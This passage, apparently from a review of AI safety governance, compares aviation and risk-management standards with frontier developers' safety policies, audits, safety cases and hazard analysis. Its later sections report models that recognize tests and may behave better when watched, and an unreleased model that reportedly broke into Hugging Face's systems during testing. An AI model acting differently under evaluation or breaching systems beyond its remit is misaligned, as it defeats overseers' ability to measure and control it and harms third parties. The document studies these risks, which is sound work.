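The FAA has a different worry, which is that the draft pays more attention to how developers work than to what they deliver. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) does in fact call the document a "process standard". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants applicants to write requirements about the trained model itself and to show that the installed system meets them. The requirements would cover six characteristics:

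- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This is another property list, but its items are easier to measure than most of the DEEL properties. It would also catch a poor network built by a team that followed every step of a good procedure. However, nobody can show that the data cover all valid inputs without first defining those inputs. For the cruising-altitude network that the FAA and Collins Aerospace worked on, engineers can probably list the relevant quantities and their ranges. They can't do this for a camera pointed at a street, so a good score on the images they collected would still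 need an argument about images they didn't collect.

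## Mapping risk-management standards onto frontier AI developers

Researchers also compare the written policies of companies that build the most capable AI models with established standards. These are usually risk-management standards, which describe how an organization should find, judge and reduce its risks. A company's policy shows what it has promised to do about dangerous models, but not whether any particular model is safe.

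### The standards and the policies

ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management for any organization. It divides the work into identifying risks, analyzing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and treating those that aren't. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages all its AI work, and accredited bodies can certify organizations that meet them. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance built around four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

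A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, which is a good reason to compare these policies with an external standard.

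### A baseline adapted from older industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a baseline for frontier AI developers, drawn from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Campos and colleagues observe that developers' policies generally don't cite the risk-management literature and depart from its norms without clear justification. Their framework has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

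It centers on a risk tolerance, the level of risk a developer commits not to exceed. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they block. For each threshold on the risk indicator, the developer sets a minimum for the control indicator.

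A simple model with invented numbers shows how the three quantities fit together. Let p be the yearly chance of the harm without safeguards, c the fraction by which safeguards reduce that chance, and T the tolerance. The developer needs

p · (1 − c) ≤ T, or c ≥ 1 − T / p

With a tolerance of 10%, a model for which p is 40% needs safeguards that remove at least 75% of the risk. If a more capable model raises p to 80%, the safeguards must remove at least 87.5%. If the best available safeguards remove only 60%, the developer has to stop at a capability for which p is 25%. Campos and colleagues expect this last case to be common, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

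A control threshold derived this way has a stated reason, which many DO-178C clauses lack, so anyone who proposes a different safeguard knows how much risk it has to remove. The weak point is p, which Campos and colleagues suggest estimating by surveying experts who have seen the test results. If the experts' estimates range from 20% to 80%, the required risk reduction ranges from 50% to 87.5%, and a company could choose the lower figure.

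Campos and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the regulator sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. They think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to state their own tolerance, since a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk without saying what it is.

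The framework also requires a search for unlisted risks through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without keeping to fixed categories. They might find that a model that learned little biology in training becomes helpful to an attacker who gives it scientific papers to read. An analyst who uses this baseline will at least notice when a company does no such search.

### Gaps in both directions

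*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, including one for medical devices. It goes through the stages of risk management one at a time and gives no scores. Unlike most of the analyses of DO-178C and ISO 26262, it also looks for useful practices that the standards lack.

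| Stage | Expected by standards, but weak or unclear in many policies | Present in some policies, but rare in standards |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Enough resources for the people responsible | Channels for reporting serious incidents, and outside tests of safeguards |
| Identification | A broad search that takes the limits of knowledge into account | A ready list of severe risks from advanced AI |
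| Analysis | Several techniques, and a link from test results to likelihood and severity | Early signs of danger that trigger deeper testing |
| Treatment | Reasons for choosing each safeguard, and a plan for applying it | Filters against misuse, and release in stages |

An analyst who looked only for gaps in the policies would have missed the right-hand column and might have recommended replacing a useful test with a more conventional procedure.

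Ziosi and colleagues also warn about the word "evaluation". In ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing the results of an analysis with the organization's criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. AI developers use "model evaluation" for a test of what a model can do, which belongs to the earlier stage of analysis. If a developer finds that a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, it has evaluated the model, but it has not evaluated the risk until it works out what harm that ability could cause and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Someone who matches the two documents by their wording could mark the requirement as met before anyone has made that decision.

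The standards define risk differently. In ISO 31000, it is the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so a delayed product launch counts. In the medical-device standard, it combines the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's policy refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some reference point. If attackers already have a 30% chance of success with other tools, and a new model raises it to 31%, the marginal risk is one percentage point. A company could accept that increase under its own policy even if the total risk were far above any tolerance a regulator would set.

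Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the structure of the standards with the specific measures in the policies. This is sensible, but they call the standards tried and tested without giving figures on how much harm the standards have prevented. The doubts about the effect of DO-178C apply here too.

### Scores for twelve policies

Stelling and colleagues turned the framework by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria and used them to score the policies of twelve developers. Each of the 780 scores is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The four parts of the framework each count for 25% of the total, and the criteria within them have their own weights.

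| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
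| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made.

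The policies do best on specifying who decides whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve score at least 50%. They do worst on several matters the older industries treat as basic. Nine score zero on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three score 10% or less. The highest score for setting a risk tolerance is Meta's 22%. No developer promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

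Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores have two causes. Seven developers score zero on internal audits, although banks and nuclear operators have long used them, so these companies could adopt a known practice. All twelve score zero on expressing their risk tolerance entirely in numbers, and nobody may yet know how to do this well for frontier AI. A total score does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure, much as an unexplained "does not apply" does not for DO-178C.

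### What the scores depend on

The weights are the researchers' own judgments of importance, and different weights give different results, as with the weighted score for ISO 26262. Leaving out governance and counting the other three parts equally puts OpenAI first with 33%, lowers Anthropic to 29%, and moves G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, from third place to fifth. (SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped G42 write its policy, as the study discloses.) Small differences in rank depend on the weights, but every policy remains far from the baseline under such changes.

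A company's total score can also barely change when it drops the promise that matters most. One criterion is whether a company will pause development if it can't put the required safeguards in place. This criterion makes up 3.25% of the total (25% × 65% × 20%). Anthropic scored 50% on it, so dropping the promise completely would lower its total by about 1.6 points, from 34% to 33%.

Scoring also requires judgment. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four parts, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, but a reviewer who has already seen a score may be reluctant to move far from it. The study partly makes up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

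A low score shows that a policy promises little that outsiders could check, not that the company is careless, since a company may do more than it promises. A high score doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, despite promising to share its test results. Their criteria also cover whether a policy sets a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

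A more serious example is OpenAI, whose policy had the second-highest score of the twelve. During a test in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The score couldn't have revealed this problem because it measured only the written policy.

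The studies by Campos, Ziosi and Stelling share an author, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, and Stelling's study takes its criteria from Campos's. Their agreement about the weaknesses of developers' policies is therefore less persuasive than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Policies that have changed since

The scores describe particular versions of the policies, and some are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, from February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause even if other developers did not, and Anthropic published a long explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further revisions, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

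Anthropic now also publishes goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that matched the hundreds of participants in bug bounties. Anthropic reports that it finished in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. Outsiders can check a dated goal more easily than a general intention, although Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met this one.

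OpenAI is also changing its policy. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the framework, and its *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

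Google DeepMind and xAI revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the scores include those changes. Some of the new wording is vaguer. An earlier Google DeepMind policy gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, while the newer one refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the later version says only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Neither company explained these changes, so readers can't tell whether they had learned something or wanted more freedom.

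### Crosswalks and what they hide

A company that deals with several standards and laws often uses a crosswalk, a table that pairs the provisions of one with those of another. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, examines crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. All three call for risk management throughout a system's life, documentation and human oversight, so one set of records can often serve more than one purpose. But Dhiman argues that pairing provisions hides three differences that better wording can't remove.

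| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance without a certificate | Voluntary standard with a certificate |
| What it governs | AI systems, and roles such as provider and deployer | The management of risk over a system's life | The organization's management system |
| How it determines risk | Mainly by whether the intended use is on a list | By measurement in context | By the organization's own assessments |

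In a typical crosswalk, the row for risk assessment pairs Article 9 of the Act, which requires a risk-management system, with NIST's Map and Measure functions and with Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a risk assessment. Suppose a bank buys a system that decides who gets a loan (an invented example, though Dhiman also uses credit scoring as one).

In its ISO assessment, the bank rates the system a moderate risk because the loans are small and employees review every refusal. It then follows the NIST framework by testing the system on past applications, and finds similar error rates for men and women. An auditor certifies the bank's management system, and somebody marks the whole row as "covered".

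The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the system is high-risk regardless of the bank's favorable measurements. Article 9 also concerns this particular product and puts the duty on its provider, here the company that sold it. The bank's certificate covers the bank's own processes and provides no evidence that the seller looked for risks while designing the system. All three entries in the row mention risk, but the bank has completed only two and has no evidence for the third.

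The opposite mistake is also possible. A use that isn't on the list may prove dangerous when someone measures its risk, and a company that looks only at the use's legal category would miss this.

The bank has some time to correct its table because the EU agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for listed uses like this one until December 2027. The Act provides for harmonized standards that will give companies a legal presumption of compliance if they follow them. Dhiman considers it a serious error to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance before officials adopt such standards.

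Dhiman proposes a single register of controls that records all three verdicts, so that a good test result never overrides a legal classification. This would have helped the bank, but the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tried it in a field study. Dhiman's table also pairs Article 9, Map and Measure, and Clause 6.1 in one row, so a reader who copies the table without the argument could repeat the bank's mistake. Adding a column that lists what each match leaves out would make that less likely.

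### The case for a strict baseline

Some policies measure a developer's risk against that of its competitors. Google DeepMind's, for example, allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with rival models. If companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the last release, the risk is 61% higher after five releases, although no single step looks large. A fixed baseline from outside the industry would make the total increase visible.

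*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a stronger argument. It was published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but doesn't speak for the institute. The three argue that engineers have to estimate the risk of a bridge or oil well failing and allow for dangers they haven't thought of, even though such a failure does limited damage. Leading AI developers themselves discuss outcomes as bad as human extinction, so they should meet at least the same expectations.

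Collman and colleagues reviewed five policies, all from early 2025 or before, and found that none met the standards. The policies identify separate threats but don't estimate the total risk, which can be much larger than the combined risk from the listed threats. Suppose a company lists ten threats and reduces the chance of each to 0.1% per year, or about 1% combined. If unlisted threats add another 3%, the total is about 4%, and three quarters of it comes from threats the policy doesn't address.

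One of Collman and colleagues' examples is highly persuasive AI. Anthropic's policy acknowledged the risk but left it out of the commitments because people didn't yet understand it well enough, even though the same policy promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to estimate the uncertainty as higher, not to leave a threat out. They also point out that several policies treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows the least, since users may later get more out of the model.

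Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities, even rough ones, as NASA does for its missions. Engineers can base such figures on records of failed valves and engines, but nobody has records of catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and a made-up figure might reassure people more than an admission of ignorance. Collman and colleagues reply that critics can challenge a published number, and that this is largely why companies should publish one. That is a good reason to publish an estimate with its assumptions, but an estimate that ranges from 0.1% to 20% can't show that a company stays within a tolerance of 1%.

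How strict the baseline should be therefore depends on what happens when a company can't meet it. Collman and colleagues expect an honest risk estimate to show that developers should stop, because they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller may reject that conclusion and still agree that a policy should state how much risk is acceptable and make some allowance for unidentified threats.

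The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real problem for a voluntary policy, but it is a better argument for applying the baseline to every developer than for lowering it. Regulators could start by requiring internal audits and a named executive responsible for risk, which need no new science. A numerical risk tolerance is harder. If a developer can't show that it meets one, somebody has to decide whether it may continue, and Campos and colleagues have good reason to want a regulator to make that decision.

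## What changes when the object is a general-purpose model

Somebody has to assess the models as well as the companies' policies. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write code, translate contracts, answer medical questions and operate other software. Safety standards rest on assumptions about the product that seemed too obvious to write down. A pedestrian detector fits these assumptions fairly well, but a general-purpose model does not, and an analyst who works through the standard clause by clause can easily miss assumptions that no clause states.

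| Assumption | Pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows what the product is for | Yes, though nobody can fully specify it | Users decide, often after release |
| It works within stated conditions | Certain roads, speeds and weather | Anyone can type anything |
| The version in use is the one somebody assessed | Yes, until the next update | Instructions, filters and tools change all the time |
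| It belongs to an identifiable system | A car | Many products, often from other companies |
| It behaves in tests as it does in use | Yes, if the images are alike | Not necessarily |

### Function, limits and configuration

Engineers normally derive requirements from a product's intended function, and tests from the requirements. Developers of frontier models can't fully do this because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, they discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Under DO-178C, developers must explain or remove any function that isn't in the requirements. Much of what a language model can do would count as such a function, and customers pay for that versatility.

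Errors are also hard to define without a fixed task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. A police force can check a number-plate reader against the actual plates. But if a language model summarizes a witness statement, two experienced detectives may disagree about whether the summary left out something important. The force can't calculate an error rate until someone decides what counts as an error.

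The operating conditions of a general-purpose model are just as open. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) looks at agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use and when. It classes Claude Code and OpenClaw as general-purpose agents because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet for a wide range of tasks. An agent that can only look up and change airline bookings is domain-specific, and an assessor could list everything it can do. The company that deploys a model can therefore restore some limits by restricting the tools the model can use, even though the model itself has none.

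A product built on a general-purpose model can change even when the model's weights are fixed, as most analyses of DO-178C assume they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists other things that affect its risk, including its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, its tools, its memory, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. If a developer can switch ten such features on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and an auditor may have tested only one.

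Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that an assistant can't send patient data outside a hospital would lapse as soon as somebody gave the assistant access to email. This is a sensible change to the usual certificate, but it requires developers to tell auditors about small changes that may not seem relevant to safety.

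### Where the system begins and ends

In aviation, safety engineers analyze the aircraft and then give the software team its requirements. This order is often reversed for general-purpose models, where one company trains the model and others later build it into products that nobody had planned when training began.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find little guidance on where to draw the boundary. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organization determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. But some companies hold several roles at once, and a customer that retrains a model on its own data becomes partly a developer. There is no standard way to list everything a product depends on, so a hazard can arise where each company thinks another is responsible.

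A correct finding about the model may also not hold for the product. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that makes many tool calls over a long period. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Developers also run many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor may approve the safest version without ever seeing the riskiest one.

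Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would give a fuller picture, but they concede that the two most thorough of their four levels of audit are not yet feasible.

### Models that recognize tests

A runway-sign classifier gives the same output for an image whether or not anyone is testing it. Some ordinary software has behaved differently in tests, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to recognize emissions tests. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to, and investigators can't find this ability in a line of code.

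*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 records of chats and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the record's score. The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

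The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. The exact figures depend on how researchers collect the records. In one experiment, which model had produced the real-use records explained about 11% of the variation in their scores, although it should have made no difference. Li and colleagues only partially correct for this.

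The benchmark shows only what models can do when asked, which leaves open whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently when they suspect one. The evidence on whether they act differently is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often a model acted covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to its written reasoning or removing them. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who did something similar with openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another group found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

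A simple calculation shows why even an occasional effect matters. Let r be the rate of bad behavior in real use, s the rate when the model recognizes a test, and q the share of tests it recognizes. If the model behaves normally in the tests it doesn't recognize, testers will observe a rate of

q·s + (1 − q)·r

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it does not detect that it is being tested, never misbehaves when it does, and detects 80% of tests. The testers observe a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests makes the figure more precise but brings it no closer to 2%. The error can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse in a simulation if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

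*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A gap analysis table that offers only "applies", "applies if adapted" and "does not apply" cannot record that outcome well. The clause calling for a test applies, and an evaluator can run the test, but the result may not show how the model behaves in use.

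### Khlaaf on borrowed methods

Some of these difficulties were clear early on. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI researchers were borrowing methods from safety engineering without the conditions that make them work. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, soon after the public began using chatbots, and it was posted again in 2026.

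FMEA, a hardware method, examines how each part of a system can fail. Engineers can often measure how frequently hardware fails, because parts wear out or break at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same flaw causes the same failure until somebody changes the design.

Even a simple safeguard such as duplication protects less against a model's errors than against a relay's failures. If a relay fails once in 1,000 uses, two independent relays both fail about once in a million. If a model misreads one input in 1,000, a second copy will usually misread the same input, so the pair is wrong almost as often as a single copy. Some randomness in a language model's answers makes little difference, because both copies learned the same mistake.

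Khlaaf concludes that techniques such as FMEA are unsuitable for uncovering the harms of AI systems. This is convincing where analysts multiply failure rates or look only for broken parts, but less so as an objection to every form of FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues found that a broad version covering software gave results similar to STPA's for a collision-avoidance system. The questions in an FMEA can also be useful when failure rates are unavailable.

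Rigorous development also can't determine how a machine-learning model will behave. Standards such as DO-178C assume that engineers determine what a system does by how they design it, but Khlaaf argues that such a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Careful coding is still worthwhile because an ordinary bug in the surrounding software can be dangerous too.

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and goals. To an engineer, following the intended goals is a system requirement, and safety covers the harm that may result even when the system meets it. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not do so if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply.

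Finally, Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model unless its use is limited, because there are too many applications to consider. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf therefore proposes assessing each intended use separately, within an operational design domain that describes the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where a problem can enter, legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake.

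### One deployment worked through

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients who ask about their prescriptions. The clinic serves adults in English and Spanish, and the model may explain only medicines a doctor has already prescribed. A nurse reads every draft before sending it. The example is invented, but its fields follow Khlaaf's template.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
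| Source of the hazard | System design |
| Hazard | The draft gives a dangerously high dose |
| Trigger | A patient writes in Spanish and uses a regional name for the medicine |
| Application | Human health |
| People | The patient, and the nurse who corrects drafts |
| Point of entry | Input data and trained model |
| Protected characteristic | Language |
| Assets | The clinic's staff and patient records |
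| Possible effect | The patient takes an overdose and dies |

For the field on people, Khlaaf uses an existing list of the roles a person may play in an automated system, from correcting its errors to being a mere "warm body". The clinic has to decide which of these roles the nurse has and whether she has enough time to do it.

Next, the assessor grades the risk. Severity runs from 1, which includes death, to 4, and frequency runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In an example, Khlaaf takes C (occasional) to mean a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the clinic gets 400 such messages a year and the model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 400 drafts, the nurse sees about one dangerous draft a year. If she misses 5% of them, about 0.05 a year reach a patient, which makes the risk 1C.

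The clinic then adds a program that compares every dose in a draft with the patient's prescription and blocks any mismatch. If the program misses 1% of errors, the rate falls to 0.0005 a year and the risk to 1D. But if the nurse gets used to good drafts and begins to miss half of the errors, the rate rises to 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year and the risk returns to 1C. Khlaaf wants assessors to recalculate the grades after each safeguard, and this example shows why they also need to recalculate when people's behavior changes.

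If the clinic later lets the model answer questions about symptoms, it needs a new safety assessment, because the first one did not cover a delayed response to a heart attack. Until then, the clinic has to enforce the original limit on the model's use. A patient can mention chest pain in a message about tablets, so something must detect this and alert a person.

Newer proposals try to build such limits into the software. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" for an agent, which includes its permitted actions, the subjects it may reason about and the conditions that must always hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends setting explicit boundaries for a general-purpose model in a safety-critical system, and using tests, formal analysis and checks during operation to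 determine how much authority the model gets. It advises against trying to verify the model completely before use.

This approach works better for the clinic than for the company that trained the model. Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to future research, so the accuracy of the grades depends on numbers that must come from elsewhere. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack won't respect the limits of an intended use, and thieves who steal the model's weights can ignore them too. The developer therefore still needs to assess what the model could do for people outside any approved deployment, even though it can't list every application.

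### Safety cases without the process behind them

An analyst who insists on every clause of an old standard keeps too much of it. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI make the opposite error, keeping the name and the basic idea but dropping most of the work that safety engineers must do before writing one.

In a conventional project, engineers develop the safety case alongside the product. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepted whatever risk remains. This work continues until the product goes out of service. Many of the AI proposals instead focus on the decision to deploy a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development,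 and for which bird-strike tests are only one part of the safety argument.

Influential papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because established industries use them. If an AI safety case uses the name but not the methods of those industries, their experience gives little reason to trust it.

Feakins and colleagues also question the narrow choice of hazards. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It isn't clear whether a slightly wrong goal counts as a hazard as soon as developers give it to a model, or only when somebody can foresee damage on that scale. A hazard log would include the wrong goal from the beginning, and the team could then decide how serious it was.

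Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative argument about two dangers: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. For each, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. In the weapons example, developers can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so they train the model on human ratings of its answers, add further safeguards because this training is imperfect, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk.

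Safety engineers reduce a risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle can also help with extreme risks, where even a tiny probability seems to make the expected harm infinite. It can do so only if somebody also sets a limit on acceptable risk. If the harm really is infinite, no cost is out of proportion, and the principle would require developers to keep spending forever or not to build the model.

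AI researchers have good reason to concentrate on finished models, because many capabilities don't exist, or aren't known, until training is over. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* accepts that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertainty and human supervision, but says their logic alone is not enough for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues say that they focus on deployment and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some later papers discuss earlier stages, though in little detail. The field is also getting outside criticism, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows.

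An argument from inability can be strong while models are weak. If a model can't plan an attack even with expert help, it matters little how developers trained it. As models improve, developers have to argue that a capable model will behave well, and tests become less reliable if the model recognizes them. Training records are worth collecting because they don't depend on how the model behaves during a test. But they don't show what the model learned, as Khlaaf pointed out, so they can't replace tests.

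### STPA inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, to a company that develops frontier AI. It notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions, but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Mylius took a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI company uses a language-model agent to help with its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The system under analysis is the entire company, including the developers who use the agent, the safeguards team, the automated monitors and the people who review the agent's work. The demonstration covers one loss, the unauthorized loss of intellectual property, and takes a list of 18 hazards as an input.

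Mylius mapped who or what controls each part of the system, listed commands that could be unsafe, and traced possible causes for four of them. One of the four commands is an order to shut down the agent, given too late. The safety team might notice a problem but hesitate because managers want the research finished, and the team might lack the authority to insist.

The causes fall into five broad groups:

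| Kind of cause | General example |
|---|---|
| Human | The design relies too heavily on one reviewer's judgment |
| Organizational | Safety staff can't overrule research managers |
| Operational | Deadlines conflict with emergency procedures |
| Technical | A safeguard contains a software bug |
| Feedback | Nobody gets confirmation that a safeguard has worked |

Evaluators who test only the model would miss most of these. The method doesn't require a complete list of the model's abilities, because it treats the model as one participant whose commands may be unsafe. It does need a defined deployment, so the analysis works for an agent inside one company but would be much harder for a model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

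Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The demonstration makes this plausible, but it doesn't compare STPA with another method on the same scenario, and the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. On the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for reliability, but an ordinary online service is much more familiar than an agent whose trustworthiness is unknown.

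### What needs adapting and what nobody has applied

A company that doesn't follow an established practice may have a good technical reason or may simply not have done the work. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues helps separate these cases. It covers risk management from planning to mitigation and classifies each open problem as a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established frameworks, or poor implementation of something people already agree on.

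Nearly half of the roughly 40 problems are conflicts with established frameworks, about a third are implementation failures, and the rest lack a scientific consensus. These proportions depend on how finely the review divides the problems, so the examples are more useful.

| Label | Examples |
|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | How to remove dangerous knowledge from a model permanently; how to keep tests valid as models improve |
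| Conflict with established frameworks | Where to draw the system's boundary; how to combine very different risks into one decision |
| Poor implementation | Making outside assessors independent; controlling the use of new models inside the company |

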